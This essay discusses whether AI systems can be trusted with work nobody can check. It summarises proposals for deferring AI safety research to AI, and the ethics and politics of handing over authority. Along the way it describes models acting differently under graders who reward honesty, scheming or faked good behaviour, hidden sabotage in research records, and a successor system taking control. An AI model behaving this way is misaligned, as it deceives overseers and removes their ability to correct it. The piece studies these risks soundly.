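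The reviewer is still easier to evaluate than the agent. It has one narrow task, and Anthropic can test it by planting commands that people know to be dangerous and counting how many it blocks. No such count can show whether the agent designed a program well. People can therefore reasonably trust the reviewer to stop familiar kinds of dangerous action, as long as they keep testing it. They have much less reason to trust an AI reviewer with work that no person can judge, because nobody could plant errors or confirm what it found.

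### Experts or instruments

Asking about an AI system's motives and explanations means treating it somewhat like a human expert. Boisseau criticized this analogy in 2026, and Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the objections fail. They say the analogy is meant to establish only that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. In their view, AI is a new kind of case in which something may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

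According to Lack and colleagues, people usually rely on an instrument such as a clock because of its design and calibration, and because it has worked for them before, without crediting it with expertise or responsibility. A washing machine's prediction of when its cycle will end is a kind of testimony, but its owner can time a few cycles and learn how far off the predictions tend to be.

If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, its owner can subtract two degrees, because he has no reason to think it reads differently when he isn't testing it. A dishonest surgeon may well behave differently when nobody is checking. The late version of o3 was like the surgeon, because whether it kept its promise depended on what it had learned about the grader. An evaluator who measured how often it broke promises under a grader that rewarded honesty, and assumed the same rate elsewhere, would have badly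 underestimated how often it broke them under other graders.

This problem can arise even if an AI system has no mind. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. The cars had no motives, but inspectors who treated them as ordinary machines got the wrong result. People wrote that software to cheat, but training can produce similar behavior in an AI system without anyone intending it.

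It therefore makes sense to speak of trusting an AI system, as long as "trust" refers to evidence about what the system does when nobody can check. The word is misleading if it leads readers to apply other assumptions they make about people, such as that someone good at one task will be good at closely related ones.

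## Handing AI research and safety work to AI systems

When an AI company uses its current system to build and test the next one, an undetected flaw can pass from one to the other. The current system may write training code that gives its successor the same flaw, and then approve the successor in a safety review. The company may later rely on that successor to look for flaws. If the company has handed over all its research, it may have nobody left who could discover the flaw.

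### How much AI systems already do

Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Anthropic's coding agent, and nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

Research also involves deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well 20 models and 24 human experts made these decisions on eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The expert or model described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one for every participant, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

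Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost of hiring the expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

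These results are a good reason to let a model choose experiments on similar tasks. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that gave quick feedback and were easy to verify. They also used an auditor based on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating, and it flagged none of Opus 5.5's own final submissions. People confirmed every case the auditor flagged, but that would not reveal cheating it missed.

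Judgment about safety research is harder to score. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposed safety experiments. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The company looked for cases on which people agree, but it estimates that researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest, which is about the same as guessing. Even a perfect score would show only that a model shares the researchers' opinions, which may be wrong.

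Measurement may also be falling behind AI capabilities. In November 2026, METR reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Full and partial deference

A company could let AI systems run experiments while people make every important decision. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks this will become harder to sustain. His essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) is mainly about full deference, in which AI systems would do nearly all the work of developing their successors, deal with outside threats such as reckless competitors, and make the strategic decisions. People would have no working way to stop them if they proved untrustworthy.

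Deference can also be partial. A company might let AI systems plan its safety research but have people decide when to train a more powerful model, and keep some safeguards that would stop a clumsy attempt by the systems to seize control. Or it might defer task by task, fully trusting a system to analyze experiments but not to change the company's security software. Greenblatt expects task-by-task deference to become important well before full deference.

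He thinks companies will go further because AI systems will work so fast. He imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies of a system, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed, so that one copy would do about a year of a person's work in a week. If people then took a month to understand the result, a rival that skipped this step could get another four years of work from each of its copies in that time.

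This argument explains why companies may defer to their AI systems, but it isn't evidence that those systems' judgment can be trusted. The pressure to defer would be much weaker if competitors agreed to slow down. Greenblatt would greatly prefer that companies gain more time, and he thinks deferring in a rush poses huge risks. He recommends it only for a company that can't get more time.

### When a mistake is final

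Whether a company should accept those risks depends heavily on whether it could undo a mistake. Suppose 1% of what an AI system approves turns out to be bad. A company first uses it to approve changes to ordinary software. A good change is worth $10,000, and a bad one costs $200,000 to find and undo. The average gain is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $200,000 = $7,900 per change, so the company should defer to the system.

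The company then considers letting the system decide whether its successor is safe enough to run the company's research and computers. If the successor is safe, deploying it now instead of after a long human investigation gains the company $50 million. If it is unsafe, it takes control and nobody can remove it, which the company counts as a $10 billion loss. With a 1% chance that the successor is unsafe, the average result of deploying it now is 0.99 × $50 million − 0.01 × $10 billion, a loss of $50.5 million, so the company should wait for the investigation.

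The error rate is the same in both cases, but the company could tolerate a rate of up to 4.8% for the software changes and only 0.5% for the successor. If the unsafe successor would harm everyone and not just the company, $10 billion is far too low, and the tolerable rate is even lower.

Averages are also a better guide when mistakes can be undone. After 100 software changes, the company can expect to have paid for one bad change and still be $790,000 ahead. But if each successor in a chain of 20 has a 1% chance of being unsafe, there is an 18% chance that at least one is, and the company can't recover by doing well on the others.

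Waiting may be dangerous too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival will cause the same disaster while the company waits, and that a safe successor could prevent it. Waiting then costs $1 billion on average, far more than deferring. Greenblatt's case for deference depends on comparisons of this kind. He thinks that deferring could make sense as a last resort when too little time is left, even if the systems are probably untrustworthy. However, a company that wants to stay ahead has a motive to exaggerate the danger from its rivals.

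A clean record on reversible tasks would not prove that an AI system can be trusted with irreversible ones. Suppose a company initially gives a 70% chance that its system is trustworthy, a 25% chance that it is careless and fails 1% of tasks, and a 5% chance that it will behave well only until it can do something irreversible. The system then completes 1,000 reversible tasks without a failure. A careless system would almost certainly have failed at least once, but either of the other two kinds would have produced the same clean record. The chance that the system is trustworthy therefore rises to about 93%, and the chance that it will behave well only until it can do something irreversible rises from 5% to 6.7%.

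A system without hidden aims could fail at the same point, because past results are weak evidence of how it will perform on a new kind of task. The company can't gain experience by letting a few unsafe successors take over. Greenblatt accepts that the company's tests would have to predict how AI systems behave in situations too dangerous to try even once.

### Good intentions and good judgment

Greenblatt sets two requirements for AI systems that people defer to. The systems must not be secretly scheming against people, and they must do good work on important tasks that nobody can check, such as deciding how to make a more capable successor safe.

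A system with no hidden aims would meet only the first requirement if it produced a safety plan that sounded convincing but overlooked a serious danger. Greenblatt thinks that if companies proceed as they do now, poor judgment, incompetence and milder misalignment account for somewhat more of the risk than scheming does. For a careful company with months to spare, he thinks scheming accounts for most of the remaining risk.

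He aims for AI judgment about as good as that of the best human safety researchers. Those researchers disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, so some of them must be badly wrong. He replies that experiments would settle many of the disagreements, and that AI systems could pursue several approaches at once. He thinks a poor choice among reasonable views would mostly waste time and effort. That is plausible for choices a company can revisit, but a wrong view about whether a successor system is safe could be fatal before any experiment corrected it.

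A company may also not welcome the sound judgment it needs from an AI system. A system that saw the situation clearly might conclude that the company had been reckless, or advise it to slow down. Greenblatt worries that the company would train the system not to voice such conclusions, or would ignore the advice. A company that did either would be deferring to the system only when the system agreed with it.

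### Testing judgment on work nobody can check

Greenblatt's proposed tests mostly concern the second requirement. He assumes the company has separately ruled out scheming and other problems that would make the tests misleading, such as a system behaving differently because it knows it is being tested. That is a large assumption, since recent models show increasing signs of recognizing tests.

He expects the most thorough tests to use fields that people already understand well. A company could train a system only on text written no later than the early days of a field such as string theory, let it do research for a long time, and compare its progress with what physicists found. Preparing the data would be laborious, and success in physics might not carry over to strategic decisions.

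A company could run a simpler test by checking whether an AI system reproduces or improves on unpublished research. Greenblatt mentions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk have such work on conceptual questions about AI. A match would be informative because the system couldn't have memorized the answers, but people would still have to judge any idea that went beyond the original work.

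In another test, the company would take a system it had never trained to make forecasts, give it large resources, and ask for the most accurate forecasts it could make. A system that tried hard might train a copy of itself for the task and combine several methods. The company would later compare the forecasts with the outcomes. This tests whether a system applies its full abilities to a task it wasn't trained for, as it would have to do in safety research.

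The company could also give the system a long trial project. If the company planned to rely on the system for five months at 50 times human speed, each copy would do about four years of human work in a one-month trial. But Greenblatt thinks checking a project of several years in a field like philosophy could take people many months or even years.

His most direct proposal is to measure how a system's behavior changes as tasks become too hard for the people who trained it to judge. For example, a company could train one version with graders who spend five minutes on each answer and another with graders who spend a day. Experts would then take a week to judge both versions on harder tasks. If the version trained with five-minute grading did nearly as well as the other, the company would have some reason to expect good behavior on tasks too hard for the experts to judge. If it did much worse,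 the company should expect problems on tasks that its own best graders can't judge well.

Such a comparison addresses the right question, but it can include only tasks that somebody can judge, so the company still has to extrapolate to the tasks nobody can judge. Greenblatt doesn't expect the results to follow a tidy curve. He also points out that in some fields people can't get a highly accurate answer however long they spend. A system that scored well in those fields might have learned to reproduce human judgment, including its mistakes.

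He thinks these tests could help a company improve its systems but would not provide high assurance. They depend on human judgment, which AI can't easily speed up before people are ready to trust it. He expects the testing to be a "huge mess" if a company has only a few months, and much easier if it has a few years.

### Systems that improve their successors

The first systems may not need to be perfect if they make later ones better. Greenblatt calls this possibility the "Basin of Good Deference." A system is in the basin if it is trustworthy, wise and competent enough to ensure that its successors are more so. He hopes people would need to get only the first step right, and AI systems would then correct the remaining faults. People would keep the power to change or shut down the systems and decide for themselves how to govern the world in the long run.

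A calculation shows how much depends on this hope. Suppose the first successor has a 2% chance of being untrustworthy. If the risk halves with each generation, the chance that the first ten successors are all trustworthy is about 96%. If the risk stays at 2%, the chance is 82%. But if each generation is harder to judge than the last and the risk grows by half each time, the chance is only about 4%. Over the first two generations, these cases would be almost impossible to tell apart.

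Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he doesn't know how hard it is to reach. Staying in it also takes work, because each new generation of AI systems has to be kept trustworthy. That might take negligible effort, or ten times the effort spent on making the systems more capable. At the high end, a company barely ahead of its rivals would be tempted to skip the work.

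Part of the AI systems' job would be to monitor whether deference was going well and to bring people back in if it wasn't. This could catch many ordinary mistakes, but it would help less with poor judgment, because a system that misjudges its successor may also misjudge whether it needs help.

### Replacing the human overseers

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, made a similar proposal in 2025, which he called passing the buck to AI. He thinks human safety researchers should aim to replace themselves safely and leave the problem of superintelligence to their AI replacements. By his definition, a company has passed the buck once AI agents do most of its software research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. He imagines agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, as much work as 5,000 people would do in eight-hour days. A person might still press a button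 to approve the results, but would not notice if the agents faked them.

Clymer asks whether AI agents would be at least as capable and trustworthy as the people they replace, because he thinks the safety of passing the buck to AI agents is too hard to assess in absolute terms. People also make mistakes, leak secrets and sabotage their employers, so replacing them could improve safety. The comparison is fair if the alternative really is a person in the same role. But it sets a low bar, and it can overlook that human overseers may catch one another's faults, whereas copies of an AI system share the same ones.

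One of Clymer's arguments relies on gradual testing. People first test the agents on tasks they can judge. The agents then test one another on gradually harder tasks, so that no step is very different from the last. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push. Alignment would likewise recover from small damage if the agents found and repaired it before more occurred. He doesn't know whether AI systems work this way, but he argues that the agents could investigate the question as well as people could.

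Another argument is that people may reach a point where doing more research themselves would add little. AI agents that imitate a company's safety researchers could do the equivalent of several years of research on whether the company should hand its safety work to AI. If they concluded that it should, and people were satisfied that the agents had worked honestly, the researchers would have little reason to repeat the work. To check the agents' honesty, Clymer suggests that people read samples of their records, with other AI tools pointing out suspicious parts. Random samples alone would be weak protection. If one of 10,000 pages contained the crucial sabotage, a person who read 500 pages at random would have a 5% chance of even seeing it.

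Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, asked Clymer how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could train a system to give good ones. He imagined a foundation that holds an essay contest to find its own mistakes, but whose judges always choose an essay that reassures them. An AI system trained on the judges' verdicts would learn to be reassuring.

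Clymer replied that imitation could be extended in steps. A system that faithfully imitates a good researcher working for three months would help create one that imitates six months of work, then a year, and so on. Eight doublings would extend three months to 64 years. Critics answered that some problems require one long train of thought, which many copies with three months each can't replace. Clymer agreed that this process was probably inefficient and said he had meant it as an illustration. He instead expected companies to train systems mostly on checkable tasks, and then teach them to revise their opinions as reasonable people do when they get new evidence.

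Judging a system by how it responds to evidence partly answers Yudkowsky, because this is probably easier than judging its conclusions. The foundation's judges might notice if a system ignored an obvious fact, but they would be less likely to notice if it ignored a subtle one or gave too much weight to considerations they already favored.

Clymer thinks people's main task is to ensure that the early systems aren't faking good behavior. Oliver Habryka asked what a company should do if it detects such faking, since training the system to stop may only teach it to hide the faking better. One suggestion in reply was to discard the system and try another training method, using the detector only to choose among methods. Suppose 80% of methods produce a scheming system and the detector catches 90% of those systems without false alarms. About 29% of the systems that pass would still be scheming,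 which is much lower than 80% but still far too high for a decision that can't be reversed.

Other readers thought Clymer had paid too little attention to judgment. One compared the AI system to a kind and well-behaved musician who takes charge of a country's economy and ruins it. The failure wouldn't show that the musician's kindness was fake. Greenblatt's second requirement covers this case, and his tests are meant to find such failures in advance. Clymer was more optimistic about the schedule, and in 2025 he expected AI companies to be able to make strong arguments for passing the buck within a couple of years if they needed to.

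### Handing over early

A company that plans to defer to an AI system also has to decide how capable that system should be at the time of the handover. Greenblatt would choose one only slightly above the minimum capability needed to take over safety research and strategy. He thinks less capable systems are less likely to be scheming, easier for people to oversee during training, and less able to seize power. Once people had deferred to such a system, it could decide whether to build a more capable one.

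A more capable system would work faster, but he doubts this would matter much. For example, suppose people need three months to prepare a system for the handover, and the work after that would take human researchers 20 months. A system 20 times as fast as people would finish that work in one month, and a system 500 times as fast would finish it in just over a day. The faster system would reduce the total only from four months to just over three.

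Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later developed this idea into a rough plan for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the company would make its systems more capable until they reached the minimum, then pause. It would spend most of its lead making them trustworthy and save the rest for the AI systems to use after the handover.

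The plan depends on finding the minimum, and nobody knows what it is. A company that handed over too early would be relying on a system that lacks the judgment to choose its successor well. In *ai 2040 plan a*, a co-author of the AI 2040 scenario, which the roadmap accompanies, favors handing over to AI systems but concedes that making them philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

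The minimum capability needed might also be dangerously high. Greenblatt considers the possibility that safety research requires learning from limited evidence as efficiently as the best human experts. An AI system with that ability could train on far more material than any person sees in a lifetime, and might soon greatly surpass people in most fields. Even the weakest adequate system would then be extremely powerful. He guesses that safety research doesn't require this ability, but he isn't confident.

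It is also uncertain whether weaker systems are safer. A more capable model might learn the intended behavior from fewer examples, so people could grade each one more carefully. Handing over early also gives up time in which the danger might recede for other reasons. A company that hands over after one month instead of six loses five months in which its rival might fail or governments might agree to slow down.

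Greenblatt guesses that AI systems that people had prepared well would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month. The roadmap nevertheless describes a takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome" of its plan. The statements are compatible because the 90% assumes good preparation. If the chance of good preparation were 50% and poor preparation always led to failure, the overall chance of success would be about 45%.

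The roadmap lists alternatives to handing the work to AI systems. A company could stop, let its rivals overtake it, and offer them whatever safety methods it had developed. It could also use AI systems that people still control to work on copying human minds into computers, so that people could keep up. With very low confidence, the roadmap estimates that copying minds would take three to five years of enormous effort, which is longer than the lead it assumes the company has over its rivals.

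Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to follow their plan. They think companies will probably keep building more capable systems while insisting that people remain in charge, because handing over control sounds more frightening. People would gradually become too slow to follow what was happening, and the AI systems would make the decisions in practice. A company that drifted into deference this way might never have tested whether its systems were ready.

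## Whether better judgment gives a right to decide

If an AI system passes every test its evaluators can devise and really does judge better than they do, they have good reason to believe its advice. Whether it should also have power over them is a separate question, which philosophers asked about human experts long before AI.

In *God and the State*, which he wrote in 1871, the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin considered whether better judgment gives a right to decide. He deferred to the bootmaker about boots and consulted the architect or the engineer about houses, canals and railroads. But he let none of them impose their authority on him, and he kept his "incontestable right of criticism and censure." A customer who always takes the bootmaker's advice is still free to go elsewhere.

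This works when a bad decision hurts mainly the person who makes it. Someone who ignores the bootmaker gets wet feet, but a landlord who ignores the engineer may kill his tenants. A town therefore needs building rules that bind even people who disagree with them, and somebody has to make those rules. Bakunin didn't think expertise qualified anyone to make them. He imagined an academy of the most distinguished scientists, whose laws always matched the latest discoveries, and called such a government a monstrosity. He argued that science is always incomplete and that power would soon corrupt the scientists. He also thought that people who obeyed laws out of reverence for a science they didn't understand would be living like brutes. That last objection applies directly to a society that obeys an AI system whose decisions it can't check.

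The political philosopher David Estlund gives a modern version of the argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008). His reply to an expert who claims the right to rule is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognizing them, but he denies that this gives those people authority. In his view, authority needs a justification that is acceptable from all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. He also warns that a group chosen for its knowledge might share an unidentified bias that does more harm than the knowledge does good.

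An AI system could meet Estlund's requirement more easily on some subjects than on others. No reasonable person would deny that DeepMind's model predicts a hurricane's path better than a mayor can. But before an AI system could establish a similar record in government, people would have to agree on what counts as governing well, and much of their political disagreement is about that.

Joseph Raz, whose account of authority inspired preemption, comes closer to letting better judgment confer authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by using their own judgment. The same authority can therefore bind some people and not others. A government might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist about the safety of drugs, for example. If Raz is right,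 an AI system could gain authority over more people, on more subjects, as the competence gap widened. But he makes an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing whom to marry is a plausible example. A defender of democracy can say that choosing a country's aims is another, though it would be odd to extend the exception to technical questions such as whether a bridge will hold.

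### Deferring on moral questions

Many government decisions are partly moral, and many philosophers find deference on moral questions more troubling than on factual ones. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realizes that it raises moral questions. Eleanor asks a friend whose judgment she trusts instead of thinking about them herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

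Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it in her own words or work out whether the same reasons count against wearing leather. Hills thinks people should aim for this understanding, partly because an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the right reasons. Nobody makes this complaint about a patient who takes the right pill because a pharmacist recommended it.

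David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that the people whom a decision might wrong matter more than the decision-maker's own moral understanding. Suppose a voter has to decide whether to support a war and knows that a friend is a better judge of such things. If the voter relies on his own judgment anyway, he exposes other people to a greater risk of injustice for the sake of that understanding. On this view, moral expertise should be treated like any other expertise.

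Enoch's argument is persuasive for anyone who knows that the friend is a better judge, but this is hard to know. Sarah McGrath has pointed out that people can check an astronomer's accuracy by waiting for a predicted eclipse, but have no independent way to check a moral adviser's. The voter has to judge his friend's record by his own current views of past wars. This works fairly well if the friend shares most of his values. If an AI system disagreed with nearly everyone about the moral importance of insects, people couldn't tell whether it had understood something they had missed or had made a mistake. Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference faces the same difficulty when people use it to choose a superintelligence's values.

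If the system explained its reasons, people with enough moral judgment to test them would gain the understanding Hills values and would no longer be deferring.

### The dispute of November and December 2026

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published on November 25, that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources said some employees thought people would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep control. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that chief executive Dario Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

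Mills also quoted executives at rival companies, whose remarks did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

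Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, whose faster decisions don't justify giving up self-government. Amodei also thought that the Axios article had blurred the difference between an AI system that governs society and one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

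Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei considers such automation clearly desirable in many cases but thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some of it. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Their stated positions are close to his. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he, too, called government by AI a "terrible idea."

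Axios stood by its article. The article and the denial could both be accurate, because employees may hold a view that their chief executive rejects. Most of Amodei's earlier remarks that Mills cited also concern tasks. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and he has said that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A passage in a 2024 essay fits his distinction less well. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding what to reward is a large part of governing. However, he presented this economy as only one possibility and added that the systems' choices could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes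 that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is still reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, instead finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since AI systems already make some decisions whenever they write code. But he thinks no AI company has a better plan than a handover, and he considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

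Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build powerful AI at all, a decision the companies have already made. This objection applies even if Amodei is entirely sincere. Amodei has proposed that democratic governments jointly oversee AI, but he said this would take years of work, and he has written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Lovely is sure that no public would vote to build it, but nobody has tested this. Democracies seldom vote on a technology before companies develop it, but they do require a license before anyone builds a nuclear reactor, so Lovely's demand has precedents where the danger is great enough.

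### What it costs to refuse

Mills reports that people who favor handing some decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars. If 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year and AI drivers would reduce this to 8,000, then 32,000 people die each year because humans still drive. Many of the dead are passengers and pedestrians who had no say in who drove, so a driver can't defend his choice by saying he is risking only himself. A health minister who overrules a system that is better at sending out ambulances is in much the same position.

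Estlund's own theory gives this argument some support, because he thinks people can have a duty to obey someone they never agreed to obey. His example is a flight attendant who orders a passenger to help with the injured after a crash. It would be wrong for the passenger to refuse, so refusing doesn't release him from the duty to obey. Perhaps people have a similar duty to accept a system's judgment if rejecting it would kill thousands.

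But the flight attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends with it. And saving lives on the roads doesn't require anyone to give up self-government, since a legislature can restrict human driving just as it bans drunk driving. The two goals conflict only if voters refuse the restriction. Estlund's objection would then apply to a company that deploys the system anyway, but people who accept the objection have to admit that respecting the vote may lead to many deaths. Amodei's "never" is also stricter than the practice of most democracies, which often give up some self-determination for security in wartime and expect to get it back.

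### Handing over for good

If people gave a superintelligent system the right to decide, they might not be able to take it back. Voters can correct a bad choice of government at the next election only if the losers leave office. If an AI system controlled a country's police, electricity and communications, people could remove it only if it let them. Even a small chance that its aims were bad would then be a serious objection to giving it that right.

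A vote to hand over power permanently would not remove this problem. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom can't entitle a person to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. A referendum that gave an AI system power forever would likewise abolish the freedom of a whole people, including those not yet born.

The system might also preserve moral mistakes that nobody had recognized yet. If such a system had taken power in 1800 and enforced the views of most voters in Europe and America, it would have kept women from voting. A wiser system might have corrected those views, but the people of 1800 would have had to trust its moral judgment without being able to check it. Even Greenblatt wants people to keep deciding how the world is governed in the long run.

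Some people expect a handover without wanting one. An engineer at a large AI company told Teslo (*Handing over humanity*, 2026) that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. His reasoning depends on his belief that nobody can prevent superintelligence. If governments could stop or delay it, people would have a third choice, and the case for handing over power would be much weaker.

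### When a task becomes government

Amodei's distinction is clear enough for one self-driving car. It is less clear for a single system that directs all of a city's traffic, because that system decides which streets get the noise and how long pedestrians wait so that drivers can save time.

Besides the size of the task, it matters how much the instructions leave the system to decide. Suppose a health ministry gives an AI system $10 million to spend. The money could save either 100 people aged 80, who would each live another 5 years, or 20 children, who would each live another 70. The first choice saves five times as many lives, but the second saves 1,400 years of life instead of 500. Medical knowledge can't settle which is better. A system told to save as many lives as possible is completing a task, but one told only to "improve health" has to choose between lives and years of life, which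 is making policy.

A government could therefore delegate a large task and still make the moral choices itself, by deciding in advance whose interests count and how much. But a system that ran an entire health service would face thousands of such choices, and no ministry could foresee them all. The system would make the rest, and officials might never notice that it had made a moral choice. It would gain real authority over the health service, even though officials still held formal authority.

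Power can also pass to AI systems through many separate decisions, each sensible. A country might let AI manage its traffic, then its hospitals, then its tax collection, without ever voting to let AI govern. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

Amodei distinguishes tasks from government, but he also wants limits on some tasks. One is building the next AI model, which is largely a matter of writing software, because AI could then advance faster than people can control. Early in November his company said that letting Claude build the next frontier model without substantial human oversight and understanding would be unsafe, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026). The article reports that he also thinks people may want to keep doing some things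 that AI does better, so that they still understand and control what matters to them. Whether people can still understand a system and take its work back is a better test than whether the work counts as a task.

Democracies already give some experts power on terms like these. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates without ministers' approval. The government chooses the inflation target, the Treasury can take over the decision in extreme circumstances, and Parliament can change the law. A legislature could give an AI system power in the same way. But statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone can see whether the Bank has missed its target, and outside economists can argue about the cause. A legislature would have much less help in judging a system that surpassed every human economist and pursued aims that nobody could measure. It might keep the right to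 take the power back without knowing when to use it, and after a few decades there might be nobody who could do the system's work.
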